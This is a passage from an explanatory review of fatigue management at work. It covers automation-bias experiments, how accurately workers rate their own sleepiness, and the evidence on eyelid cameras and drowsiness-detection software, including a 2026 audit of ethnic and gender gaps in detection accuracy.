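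The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure looks too high, and it would make distrust a far more common mistake than over-reliance. The paper describes the analysis as limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which comes to 519 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. The public's numbers match in the same way. The rejections therefore probably include many trials in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right and had no reason to change their answer.

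Both groups responded in much the same way to AI and human advisers. Describing the adviser as extensively tested had more effect on the cadets, who then changed their answers nearly twice as often. If supervisors respond similarly, a manufacturer's statement that its fatigue score is scientifically validated might influence them more than knowing that the score comes from a computer.

### Whether experts are less biased in their own work

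Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to work out why experiments on automation bias disagree. Nine of the studies they collected found it and four did not. (Their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

Five of the studies that found bias recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them jobs such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers have an incentive to finish quickly and no stake in the answer. Two more studies used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks that were not part of their work. Three tested experts on tasks they do in their work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

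This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the worst laboratory figures overstate what happens at work. But counting studies for and against ignores how large each one was, and a small study can easily miss a moderate bias. The mammogram experiment is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Reading mammograms is part of a radiologist's job, yet wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists more than half the time. This may be partly because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. They also had no second instrument to consult, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

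It is unclear whether a supervisor counts as an expert here. Someone who has run a mine's night shift for years knows a lot about trucks and rosters, but may have had no training in recognising fatigue and little feedback on their guesses. Unlike a crowd worker, though, they have a stake in the result. Such a supervisor would probably handle wrong advice less well than the experts in these studies but better than the crowd workers.

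### Training people to expect errors

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, one group experienced alarms that failed to go off, while the other was only told that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the plant better and made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as often.

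People seem to have learned about the particular failure they experienced, not about the aid in general. Showing supervisors a recording of a driver who nodded off without triggering the camera might encourage them to radio drivers more often, but it might not make them question a low roster score. Still, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than periods in which the aid worked.

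Explaining automation bias to people has made them less likely to follow wrong advice. In a second experiment with the flight simulation, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of instruction. The first group was told that they could check the aid's directives, and the second that they must. The third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directives, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. None of the instructions reduced omission errors.

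*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is consistent with Skitka's result if "prevent" means eliminate, because the best-trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. A company might do better by combining an explanation of the bias with practice on real failures, since the two methods reduced different errors. This would take some training time and might reduce trust in correct outputs. Skitka counted only omission and commission errors in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the trained students also began to reject good advice.

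Simple reminders have a mixed record. Half of Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, and it had no effect. The students in the first experiment had also heard that the aid was fallible. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI on people classifying tissue samples for an invented disease. One of its three experiments tested whether emphasising how often the AI is wrong helps. A warning with a specific error rate may be harder to ignore than a standing instruction to check everything.

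### Accountability and a second person

Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce pilots' over-reliance on automation by making them accountable for their decisions, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been conscientious pilots who would have checked anyway. On this evidence, requiring a supervisor to sign beside each fatigue score would not achieve much.

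Adding a second person, which costs far more, did not help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring the display. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong directives as the individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same conclusion in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

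The second student also had up to 75 multiplication problems to work through, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Someone with nothing else to do might have caught more, but in many workplaces the second person is a manager who also has other work. The experiment shared a weakness with many camera systems, in that both people were looking at the same display. It did not test whether a second supervisor who talks to the driver without seeing the score would work better.

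### Deciding first and seeing explanations

Supervisors could also judge for themselves before looking at the score. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming an opinion. Letting people form a hypothesis first led to more appropriate use of the AI and more accurate decisions.

The cadets, the pathologists and the participants in the radiography experiment all gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and wrong advice still changed some of their minds. The pathologists saw the advice two weeks after their first answer, so they may not have remembered it. Wrong advice might change fewer minds if people wrote down their first judgement and could still see it when the score appeared.

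The main drawback of this method is the time it takes. A supervisor signing on forty drivers would have to form forty opinions first, and some supervisors would probably put down "fine" for everyone to get to the scores. The method also suits roster scores better than camera alarms, which need an immediate response.

Explaining how an AI reached its answer has had inconsistent results. Some studies that Ziadeh and Knoche review found that describing a model's training data, uses and known weaknesses made people less likely to over-trust it, while others found that this information only added to the workload. Explanations tended to help when people had to assess a prediction from numerical data, and mattered less when they could look at the original text or image and judge for themselves. By this reasoning, a supervisor could benefit from a note that a roster score does not include how the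 driver actually slept, but might benefit less from an explanation of a camera alert when the video is available.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can occasionally make things worse by increasing people's trust in wrong recommendations. A detailed breakdown of a low fatigue score could look like proof that somebody has considered everything.

### A person's word against a machine's output

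When a driver says they are too tired but the score is low, the supervisor has two conflicting sources. Three smaller experiments in Skitka's report come closest to this situation, although in those experiments both sources were instruments.

Seventy students imagined flying a plane with two engines. In the story, they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated accuracy of the computer and the gauges (50, 80 or 90 per cent for each) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

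Automation bias disappeared, and students generally went with whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, students showed no clear preference. There was also no general preference for the computer in versions about a car and a nuclear power plant. Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulation had followed wrong directives because they failed to look at the gauges, not because they looked and dismissed them.

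If that is right, automation bias explains some failures in fatigue monitoring better than others. It fits cases where a tired driver says nothing and the supervisor sees a low score and never asks how the driver feels. It is a weaker explanation when the driver has complained, since the supervisor can hardly have missed the complaint. A supervisor who sends that driver out anyway may trust the score more than the driver, or may have another reason, such as needing to keep a train running.

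There are two problems with relying on this result. First, the students answered questions about imaginary events. The pilots with the false fire warning also gave sensible answers on paper, but they had acted differently in the simulator. Second, the students knew exactly how reliable each source was. A supervisor has no such figure for a particular driver, and may not have a trustworthy one for the software.

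In the car and nuclear stories, people showed a different bias. When one source indicated a need for action and the other did not, they tended to favour action, whichever source it was. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average in the nuclear story was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Supervisors with the same tendency would stop a truck if either the driver or the score gave cause for concern. But the students faced no consequences for shutting down an imaginary reactor. In the car story, the preference for action disappeared when pulling over meant stopping in a dangerous neighbourhood, and stopping a truck also has drawbacks for a supervisor.

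The aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues included human advisers, but each participant heard from either a human or an AI on a given picture. The human was also an analyst commenting on an aircraft, not someone describing how they felt. No experiment described here included a person whose report about their own condition contradicted an automated output, so none directly measures how often people believe a fatigue score over a tired worker.

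These experiments also provide little evidence about tired decision-makers. Psychologists have occasionally tested sleep-deprived people with decision aids, but nearly all the participants described here were presumably rested, and none was near the end of a night shift. The sessions were also too short to reveal complacency that takes an uneventful year to develop. Even *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), which put 38 intensive-care doctors in a physical simulation of their workplace, studied each of them for only about an hour.

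Laboratory aids also fail unusually often. The aid in Skitka's experiment was wrong on 12 per cent of events, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong on 30 per cent of the later cases. People might rely even more on a workplace system if they seldom see it fail. But real supervisors can be responsible for a death, which ought to make them more careful than students. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

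A more direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could record drivers describing how they feel, some after a full night's sleep and some after four hours of sleep, and measure their reaction times as a separate check. Working supervisors would then listen to the recordings, see fatigue scores that sometimes contradicted them, and decide who should drive. Swapping the scores between drivers would show how much the score alone changes the decision. Running the test at four in the morning, with a bonus for every truck kept moving, would bring it closer to real working conditions.

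## How well workers judge their own fatigue

Giving a worker's own word more weight than a fatigue score makes sense only if tired people can tell they are tired and are willing to say so. A worker may react slowly without feeling sleepy, feel sleepy but underestimate the danger, or know they are unsafe but say they are fine because they need the shift. Researchers know much more about what people feel than about what they tell a supervisor.

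### Rating scales and reaction times

Most of the studies here use the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. A rating of 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, 7 means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort, and 8 means sleepy and needing some effort to stay awake. Torbjörn Åkerstedt, who helped develop the scale, explains in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* that its top point had to be an overpowering sleepiness that everyone could recognise. A rating takes seconds and covers only the last five or ten minutes.

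Researchers compare these ratings with brain waves, eye closures or reaction times on the psychomotor vigilance test. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 16 women whose ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with such measures, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of that size means the ratings account for about a third of the variation in performance. According to the review, a rating of 7 or more may indicate impaired performance.

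### Two weeks of short sleep

*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes an experiment that provides the strongest evidence against relying on self-report alone. Healthy adults living in a laboratory had a fixed amount of time in bed each night for 14 nights. Thirteen people had four hours, another 13 had six hours, and nine had eight hours. They all got up at 07:30 and took a ten-minute vigilance test every two hours. In a separate experiment, 13 people went without sleep for three nights.

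Lapses in attention kept increasing in both short-sleep groups. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a scheduling-software company, reports that by the end of the fortnight, people with six hours in bed lapsed about as often as people who had missed one night's sleep, and people with four hours about as often as those who had missed two. Van Dongen said in HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose* that well-rested participants had at most one lapse per test, while those short of sleep had up to 16.

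Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then almost levelled off. On the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale, they rose only about one point over 14 nights of short sleep, compared with more than two points over three days without sleep. Ratings in the four-hour and six-hour groups climbed at about the same rate, although the four-hour group performed much worse. So a driver who has slept six hours a night for a fortnight might sincerely report being a bit tired while reacting like someone who has been up all night. Some rosters leave people this short of sleep, such as the Australian regulator's example of fourteen consecutive night shifts.

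Hours awake tracked the decline better than feelings did. As Soon reports, lapses increased almost in a straight line with the total time people spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day:

excess wakefulness = number of days × (hours awake per day − 15.84)

If time in bed counts as sleep, someone who gets six hours a night for 14 days spends 14 × (18 − 15.84), or about 30, hours awake beyond the daily threshold of 15.84 hours. Four hours a night gives an excess of about 58 hours. Someone who misses one night and stays up until the next bedtime has been awake for 40 hours, about 24 of them in excess, and a second missed night brings the excess to about 48. These totals roughly match the comparison between the groups. The threshold varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 3.6 hours, so it would make a poor limit for individuals.

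Participants' sleepiness ratings in the experiment stayed above their starting level, so they knew they were sleepier than usual but mainly failed to notice that they were getting worse. They rated how sleepy they felt, not how fast they could react. The 48 participants, only six of them women, were aged 21 to 38, slept at night and had no caffeine.

Theta activity, a common brain-wave marker of sleepiness, did not track the decline either. Van Dongen and colleagues measured it in six people from each group, and it rose no more in those who slept less. With so few people this is weak evidence, but a device that relies on theta activity might also miss the decline that sleepers fail to notice.

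Other experiments found gaps of different sizes. In one that Soon describes, 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week, and the performance of the five-hour and seven-hour groups also seemed to level off. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* cites several studies in which ratings jumped after the first short night and then rose slowly, but also one in which they built up strongly from the second night. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, a study of young men, the average Karolinska rating was 3.2 before the short nights, 4.7 after four of them and still 4.7 after seven. Ratings rose significantly in the morning but not in the evening. If shift workers are similar, those who rate themselves when they sign on in the evening may understate their fatigue.

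Self-ratings are also a poor way to compare people. Van Dongen and Hursh, in *Fatigue, Performance, Errors, and Accidents*, report that the people who feel sleepiest after losing sleep are often not the most impaired. A supervisor with one driver who says 7 and another who says 5 cannot assume that the second is the safer choice. (Hursh developed a commercial roster model, so he has some interest in this conclusion.)

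### Whether drivers notice before they leave the lane

People seem to notice sleepiness much better after a single bad night. In *Falling asleep whilst driving*, Reyner and Horne (1998) limited 28 young adults to five hours of sleep, then had them drive a simulator along a dull road for two hours the next afternoon. Every 200 seconds, the drivers rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale and said how likely they were to fall asleep in the next few minutes.

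All four wheels left the lane 80 times, which the researchers took as a sign that the driver had fallen asleep. In 83 per cent of these incidents, the driver's sleepiness rating at the time was 8 or 9. The few incidents in which drivers said they were not sleepy came within 15 minutes of a rating of 8 or 9, so those drivers had apparently decided that the sleepiness had passed. Twelve drivers who reported little or no sleepiness at the start of the session later left the lane, after rating themselves 7 or higher for an average of 43.5 minutes.

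*Awareness of sleepiness when driving* (Horne and Baulk, 2004) found that 38 drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness changed together with their brain waves and lane drifting. *I think I'm sleepy, therefore I am*, a systematic review by Cai, Manousakis and colleagues, concluded that drivers are aware of their sleepiness. Drivers' ratings were less closely linked to driving errors than to physical signs such as eye closure, and the link was weaker on real roads than in simulators.

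One reason to doubt simulator results is that the drivers are in no danger. Anderson, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Feeling sleepy?*, therefore used a real car on a closed track, with an observer who had a second brake pedal. Sixteen night-shift workers drove for two hours after a night's sleep and again after a night's work, and rated their sleepiness every 15 minutes. Each time the observer had to brake, which counted as a near-crash, the driver had given a rating of 7 or more in the previous 15 minutes.

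Drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness predicted smaller failures less well than near-crashes. Anderson and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The Karolinska scale scored 0.90 for near-crashes but only 0.65 for crossing a lane marking, and slightly higher for microsleeps. The lane result may reveal little about how well drivers judge their sleepiness, because they crossed the markings almost as often when rested (105 times) as after a night shift (117 times). Something other than sleepiness presumably caused most of those crossings, but that explanation is less convincing for microsleeps.

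These studies are not very independent. Horne worked on both simulator experiments and the review, and several of the review's authors also ran the track study. There were also few near-crashes. But Flynn-Evans and Hilditch (2026), in *NASA Study Highlights Short Haul Pilot Fatigue Issues*, report a similar pattern on the job among 159 airline pilots, who completed about 8,000 reaction-time tests and fatigue ratings. Test results and ratings were both worst between about 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. The two therefore agreed on average, but individual pilots could still have misjudged their own fatigue.

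In some of the studies that found poor self-knowledge, people rated their general tendency to become drowsy rather than how drowsy they felt at the time. In *Predicting drowsiness accidents from personal attributes, eye blinks, and ongoing driving behaviour*, 26 people drove a simulator at night. Their opinion of how susceptible they were to drowsiness was a poor predictor of their driving, while frequent eye closures of more than a second were a good one. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a 2026 simulator study of male drivers, used the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate how likely they are to doze in everyday situations. Their answers had no association with accidents, but obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, did. Employers who want to know how tired workers are on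 a particular night should ask them about that night, and a questionnaire at hiring may miss people whose sleep has been bad for years.

### Sleepiness and the expectation of danger

Drivers can know that they are sleepy and still expect to stay awake. When drivers in Reyner and Horne's study rated their sleepiness 8, meaning they were already making an effort to stay awake, they mostly said they would "possibly" fall asleep. They called falling asleep likely or very likely only 21 per cent of the time, and unlikely or very unlikely 18 per cent of the time. In Anderson's track study, drivers had said sleep was likely or very likely before only half of the near-crashes.

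The Association for Psychological Science's *Can People Tell When They're Too Sleepy to Drive Safely?* describes another simulator study, by Williamson and colleagues. Drivers who rated themselves sleepier crashed at four times the rate of those who did not feel tired. The researchers noted that drivers who recognise the symptoms of sleepiness do not automatically see them as dangerous.

The moment of falling asleep is especially hard to judge. Watling's *Self regulation of Driving Cessation* (2016) cites research in which some people who had slept only two hours had limited ability to predict when they would fall asleep. People may also not realise afterwards that they slept. Reyner and Horne cite laboratory work in which sleepers woken within two minutes typically denied having slept. A driver who disputes a camera's fatigue alert may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

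Activity can hide sleepiness as well. In the three experiments of *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people rated themselves 1.2 to 1.5 points sleepier after supervising a self-driving car than after driving it themselves. The dull task may have made them sleepier, or it may have let them notice sleepiness that driving had hidden. Either way, a haul-truck driver who feels alert while chatting at the start of a shift may feel much sleepier after an hour alone in the cab.

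Asking workers about particular symptoms may help. In Anderson's study, drivers had reported struggling to keep their eyes open before 90 per cent of near-crashes, but had reported a dropping head before only 30 per cent. A driver who waits for that second sign may wait too long. *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* (Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that many employees cannot report their own fatigue well without a formal tool, even after training.

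### What workers feel and what they say

At work, a driver who feels like an 8 might say "bit tired, I'll be fine" to avoid losing a shift, a risk that participants in these experiments did not face.

Pay is the most obvious reason workers under-report fatigue. An hourly-paid driver who is stood down without pay is certain to lose wages, while a crash that night is unlikely. Stigma matters too, particularly in a crew where everyone is short of sleep and one person's absence means more work for the rest. *Estimating presenteeism from repeated smartphone-based multimodal behavioral responses* (Noguchi, Doki and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that employees defensively play down stress and strain. Workers may also fear discipline, since reporting fatigue can lead to questions about how they spent their time off. Reyner and Horne say that after a crash, drivers tend to deny having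 fallen asleep, and suggest embarrassment, self-incrimination and loss of insurance cover as possible reasons.

The paperwork can also deter people from reporting fatigue. Klemets and Karlsson (2025) write in *Addressing the Need for Scalable Fatigue Feedback from Pilots* that a fatigue report takes a pilot 10 to 15 minutes, and that exhausted pilots often do not file one. The number of reports also changes with reminders from management and with labour disputes, so a month with few reports is poor evidence that crews were rested.

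Klemets and Karlsson, who work for the crew-rostering software company Jeppesen, gave pilots an app that recorded a Karolinska rating in an average of 22 seconds. The app collected more than 250,000 ratings in a year, including some from pilots who felt fine. The accounts were anonymous, which probably encouraged honesty but would also prevent a supervisor from using a rating to decide whether a particular pilot should fly that night.

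Workers may also exaggerate their fatigue to avoid an unpopular shift or put pressure on an employer. But extra reports during a dispute aren't necessarily false, because the dispute may make workers more willing to report real fatigue. None of the studies here compared what workers told a supervisor with how tired they had privately felt, so it is unclear how large any of these distortions are.

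### What a worker knows and a sensor does not

Workers can report some useful information without judging their own alertness. A driver who slept three hours because of a sick child can report this correctly while wrongly feeling wide awake. Workers can also report a new medication that causes drowsiness, daytime building work next door, a second job or a long drive to the site.

Roster models and cameras record none of this. A sleep tracker might record the three hours, but it would not show that the child is still ill and that tomorrow will probably be just as bad. The NASA researchers had to ask their pilots about hotel noise, room temperature, workload and hassles during the flight, because no instrument would have recorded these.

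Sprajcer and colleagues found only one study of fatigue reporting systems. In that study, the reports revealed hazards that would otherwise have stayed unknown.

Noguchi and colleagues roughly compared what people say with how they look and sound. Office workers recorded short videos answering "How are you feeling today?", and psychiatrists rated how well each person was functioning at work. Software that used only the face and voice predicted these ratings far worse than software that also used the words, and the words alone worked about as well as all three together. The comparison somewhat favours words because the psychiatrists had heard them too, and the study covered health problems in general, not just fatigue.

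Supervisors could ask "When did you wake up?" and "How much have you slept in the last two days?" before "Are you OK to drive?" Workers can lie about their sleep too, but someone who misjudges how tired they are can still answer the first two questions correctly.

### Why "I am tired" deserves more weight than "I am fine"

In the track study, low sleepiness ratings predicted whether a near-crash would follow more reliably than high ones. No near-crash followed a low rating, but most high ratings were not followed by one. The best cut-offs for the Karolinska scale, blurred vision and nodding off caught every near-crash but also gave false alarms in 23 to 36 per cent of the periods without one. These false alarms do not show that the drivers misjudged how they felt, because a driver can be sleepy and still get through a quarter of an hour without a near-crash.

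The low ratings were also easier to get right than a statement at the start of a shift. They covered only the previous five minutes, the drivers gave them on request every 15 minutes, and no wages were at stake. A worker who says "I am fine" at the start of a twelve-hour shift is predicting how they will feel for the rest of it, possibly after weeks of short sleep. Long-term sleep loss, a busy start to the shift, overconfidence about staying awake and fear of losing pay all push workers towards understating their fatigue, and much less pushes them towards overstating it.

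Workers' forecasts of their own fatigue can still be useful. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of healthcare workers driving home after very long shifts, in which workers had rated their fatigue above 6 before 91 per cent of the drives that went wrong. But this result may not apply to forecasts made before a shift, because a commute is much shorter and these workers had already finished their shifts.

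A supervisor could reasonably accept "I am tired" without further proof but check "I am fine" against hours of sleep, hours awake or a short test. If a device flags a worker who feels fine, the worker's denial should carry little weight unless the worker can give a checkable reason for a false alarm, such as sunglasses that confuse the camera. If the device clears a worker who feels exhausted, its result should outweigh the worker's report only if the device is very good at detecting fatigue.

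How much more weight a report of fatigue deserves than "I am fine" depends partly on whether the employer pays for the lost shift. If reporting fatigue costs a night's wages, few people will do it lightly, so each report is strong evidence, but many tired workers will stay silent. If the employer pays, a few people may take advantage, which makes a single report slightly less convincing. "I am fine" becomes more believable, though, because the worker no longer loses money by reporting fatigue.

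## How well devices and roster models detect fatigue

Two figures describe how well a device detects fatigue. Sensitivity is the share of dangerously tired people it flags, and specificity is the share of alert people it leaves unflagged. A buyer needs both, because a device that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity and one that flagged nobody would have perfect specificity.

Developers often publish only accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection* (Salas Yupanqui, Llanque Tipo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of drowsiness-detection software. All 33 gave an accuracy figure or an equivalent, but the reviewers found none that reported how often the software missed drowsiness. They warn that the datasets contain far more video frames of alert drivers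 than of drowsy ones. If 95 frames in 100 show an alert driver, software that never raises an alarm is 95 per cent accurate.

### What researchers test devices against

To count misses and false alarms, researchers need a separate way to judge who was tired. They may record brain waves (EEG), measure reaction times, ask the driver, or have experts rate videos of the driver's face. *Occupational and Driving Challenges Within Sleep Medicine* describes EEG as the most comprehensive source of information on alertness, but impractical for continuous use on shift.

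Which measure of drowsiness performs best can depend on what it is compared with. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) describes a simulator study in which 13 adults drove after four or eight hours of sleep. Blink duration was most closely related to drivers' own sleepiness ratings, microsleeps to line crossings, and the speed of rapid eye movements to the number of incidents, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise any of the three as the best measure in the study.

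Even researchers who use the same reference may set different cut-offs for drowsiness. Adão Martins and colleagues found that some studies counted people as drowsy from 5 on the Karolinska scale, others from 7 and others only at 9. A driver who reports a 6 therefore counts as drowsy in one study and alert in another. One team found that its software did better with cut-offs that separated the alert and drowsy groups more widely. Wider separation makes the test easier, but a supervisor probably needs most help with the borderline cases.

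Some tests compare a device with a measure close to its own input. In one study that Adão Martins and colleagues reviewed, a system using heart signals and skin temperature reached 94.3 per cent accuracy over 30 days outside the laboratory, but its reference was heart-rate variability, which comes from the same heart signal. *Improved drowsiness detection in drivers through optimum pairing of EEG features*, published in May 2025, used eyelid closure to label the brain waves of 50 people in simulated driving. Software trained on those labels learns which brain waves accompany drooping eyelids, so it may miss a tired person whose eyes stay open.

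Self-report creates a similar problem. In *Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2025) had 12 people wear a heart monitor in daily life for 14 days and rate their own fatigue. Software trained on these ratings sorted the heart signals into normal, slightly fatigued and fatigued with 83.3 per cent accuracy. Yet the paper cites aviation research in which 70 to 80 per cent of pilots reported their fatigue inaccurately on rating scales.

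Suppose a device like this reproduced people's ratings of their own sleepiness perfectly. A driver who has slept six hours a night for two weeks and feels only slightly sleepy would get a reading of slightly sleepy. That reading would match what the driver told the supervisor, but it would add nothing about how well the driver can react. The device might still expose a driver who feels exhausted and says otherwise to keep the shift, but it would miss impairment that the driver doesn't notice.

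European car regulation also relies on self-ratings. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the technical requirements for drowsiness warnings in new vehicles, including a test with human participants. According to Optalert's *Direct Mapping to the KSS*, a system may warn the driver at 7 on the Karolinska scale and must warn at 8. Manufacturers can use another measure, such as the one Optalert sells, if they show that it is valid. A car can therefore comply without warning a driver at 7, the level that preceded every near-crash in the track study of night-shift workers.

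### Eyelid cameras

The best evidence for eyelid measurement comes from vigilance tests. Abe, a sleep researcher at the University of Tsukuba, describes a 1998 experiment by Dinges and colleagues in which ten healthy adults stayed awake for 42 hours. PERCLOS, the measure of eye closure, tracked their lapses in attention more closely than brain waves or blinks did. Most later experiments with similar tests found that PERCLOS rose with sleep loss.

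Driving is harder to monitor because drivers move their heads and look around. Of the 16 driving-simulator comparisons Abe tabulates, only two found no change in eye closure. Of the six on roads and test tracks, three found no change or difference. One of those three compared people with and without sleep apnoea over a week of ordinary driving, so it did not directly test sleep loss. Even where eye closure rose, the result was a group average, which does not show how many tired drivers a camera would have flagged.

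Researchers kept younger and older drivers awake for 29 hours, then had them drive round a closed track for two hours with a camera from Seeing Machines, the company that makes Guardian. PERCLOS rose in the 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 but not in the 17 aged 50 to 65, although the older drivers drifted more within their lane after the night without sleep. Abe suggests that inattention had impaired their driving without causing their eyes to close. Guardian's alarm depends on how long a single eye closure lasts, so these results do not establish its miss rate. They are still a reason not to treat open eyes as proof of fitness to drive, particularly in a fleet with many drivers over 50.

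Results in shift workers were also mixed. Nurses' eyes were closed for more of the time when driving home after a night shift than when driving to work. A track experiment, apparently the same one in which drivers' own ratings predicted near-crashes so well, found no change in this measure after a night shift. However, a composite score based on several features of blinks, from the same Optalert system, did rise. The weakness may therefore lie in this one measure rather than in eye monitoring generally.

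In another study, 22 young adults drove a simulator after a normal night and after a night without sleep. After the sleepless night, eye closure (PERCLOS) rose on one device but not on another, which sampled the eyes only three times a second and could follow only a limited range of gaze. Systems also define eye closure differently. Some exclude blinks shorter than 250 milliseconds, others exclude those shorter than 500, and some count an eye as closed when they cannot find the pupil. A fleet that buys a camera because PERCLOS has been validated may therefore be relying on tests that don't apply to that camera.

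Eyelid measures can still detect danger that a questionnaire misses. In *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, researchers counted a drowsy episode when the eyes stayed closed for at least two seconds or for 30 per cent of the time. These episodes were associated with simulator accidents, but the drivers' questionnaire answers were not. Abe also describes a two-week study in which blink duration and PERCLOS, measured before night-shift workers set off, were the best predictors of microsleeps at the wheel. The researchers defined a microsleep as an eye closure of more than half a second, so they were again using eyelid measures both to make the prediction and to check it.

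### Near-perfect scores on public videos

Newer camera software gets much higher scores. *A semi supervised neural framework for real time drowsiness detection* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.99, 99.34 and 95.94 per cent on three public datasets. These figures are hard to apply to a truck cab, partly because some public videos show people acting drowsy, and real fatigue can look quite different. Participants in datasets of simulated drowsiness often open their mouths wide, imitate yawns and exaggerate their gestures, according to *Emotion-Aware Contextual Modelling for Robust Driver Fatigue Detection*. The paper adds that smiling, squinting, reflections or glasses can make open eyes look closed, which would produce false alarms for alert drivers.

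Salas Yupanqui and colleagues found only two studies that compared accuracy in difficult conditions with a baseline. Accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline in both, in low light in one study and with a partly covered face in the other. Night shifts combine low light with the highest risk of sleepiness. Infrared cameras may reduce the problem, but a test in a bright room cannot establish by how much.

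None of the 33 studies ran its software on the kind of computer that fits in a vehicle. One program with 99.94 per cent accuracy took between 0.86 and 1.83 seconds to process each frame, so a driver could have a microsleep while it analysed a single image. Three faster programs combined accuracy above 95 per cent with processing times under 30 milliseconds, but they ran on desktop or workstation graphics cards. The reviewers' search, which ended in October 2025, covered only open-access papers and looked for terms such as "accuracy", so manufacturers may have better unpublished tests.

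### The 2026 audit of six drowsiness models

An average can also hide large differences between drivers. In November 2026, *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* by ALFIE, an EU-funded project on assessing AI, described the company Catalink's audit of six drowsiness models. Catalink tested five publicly available models and one of its own. It ran each model on full camera images and on images cropped to the face, which gave 12 configurations.

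The test set contained about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets, half showing alert drivers and half drowsy ones. Five people labelled each driver's perceived ethnicity and gender, and noted any glasses or facial hair. Two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

The main comparison used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both kinds of error:

F1 = 100 × (2 × correct alarms) ÷ (2 × correct alarms + misses + false alarms)

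A model that catches 80 of 100 drowsy drivers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 alert ones scores 80. In every configuration, scores for the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups differed by 27 to 42 points. The groups that most often scored near the bottom were drivers labelled African or Middle Eastern. Too few test images cannot explain the low scores for Middle Eastern drivers, because few groups in the test set were larger.

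Differences by gender were less consistent. Seven of the 12 configurations performed better for men than for women. But one model missed 31 per cent of drowsy women and 15 per cent of drowsy men, a gap that was not visible in its overall accuracy. With such a model, the absence of an alert is less reassuring when the driver is a woman, but a supervisor is unlikely to know that.

Glasses made detection worse in nine configurations, as might be expected, since they obscure the eyes. Beards made it better in nine, but they are unrelated to how someone slept, so the models had probably learned an accidental pattern in their training images. Two models appeared fairest on an averaged score only because they were close to guessing, which made them about equally inaccurate for everyone.

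The audit tested still images, in which a blink and a microsleep can look identical, and did not include commercial fleet cameras. If most drivers from one group came from the same dataset, that dataset's lighting or camera might also explain part of the gap. Because F1 combines misses with false alarms, the ethnic gaps alone do not show whether a group would have more undetected drowsiness or more wrongful stoppages.

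Catalink has some commercial interest in the subject because its staff also develop models (Lamprou, Christodoulou and Avgerinakis, *Driver Drowsiness Detection on the Edge*, 2026), but the audit found large ethnic gaps in the company's own model too. Grzelak and Brandao's *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, an earlier audit of a drowsiness algorithm for differences by gender and ethnicity, found similar problems. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) found that the errors of software that estimates where people are looking also vary by ethnicity and gender, although the worst-served group differed between models. A single overall miss rate is therefore not enough, and a fleet operator could ask a manufacturer for separate rates by group, in the dark and with glasses.

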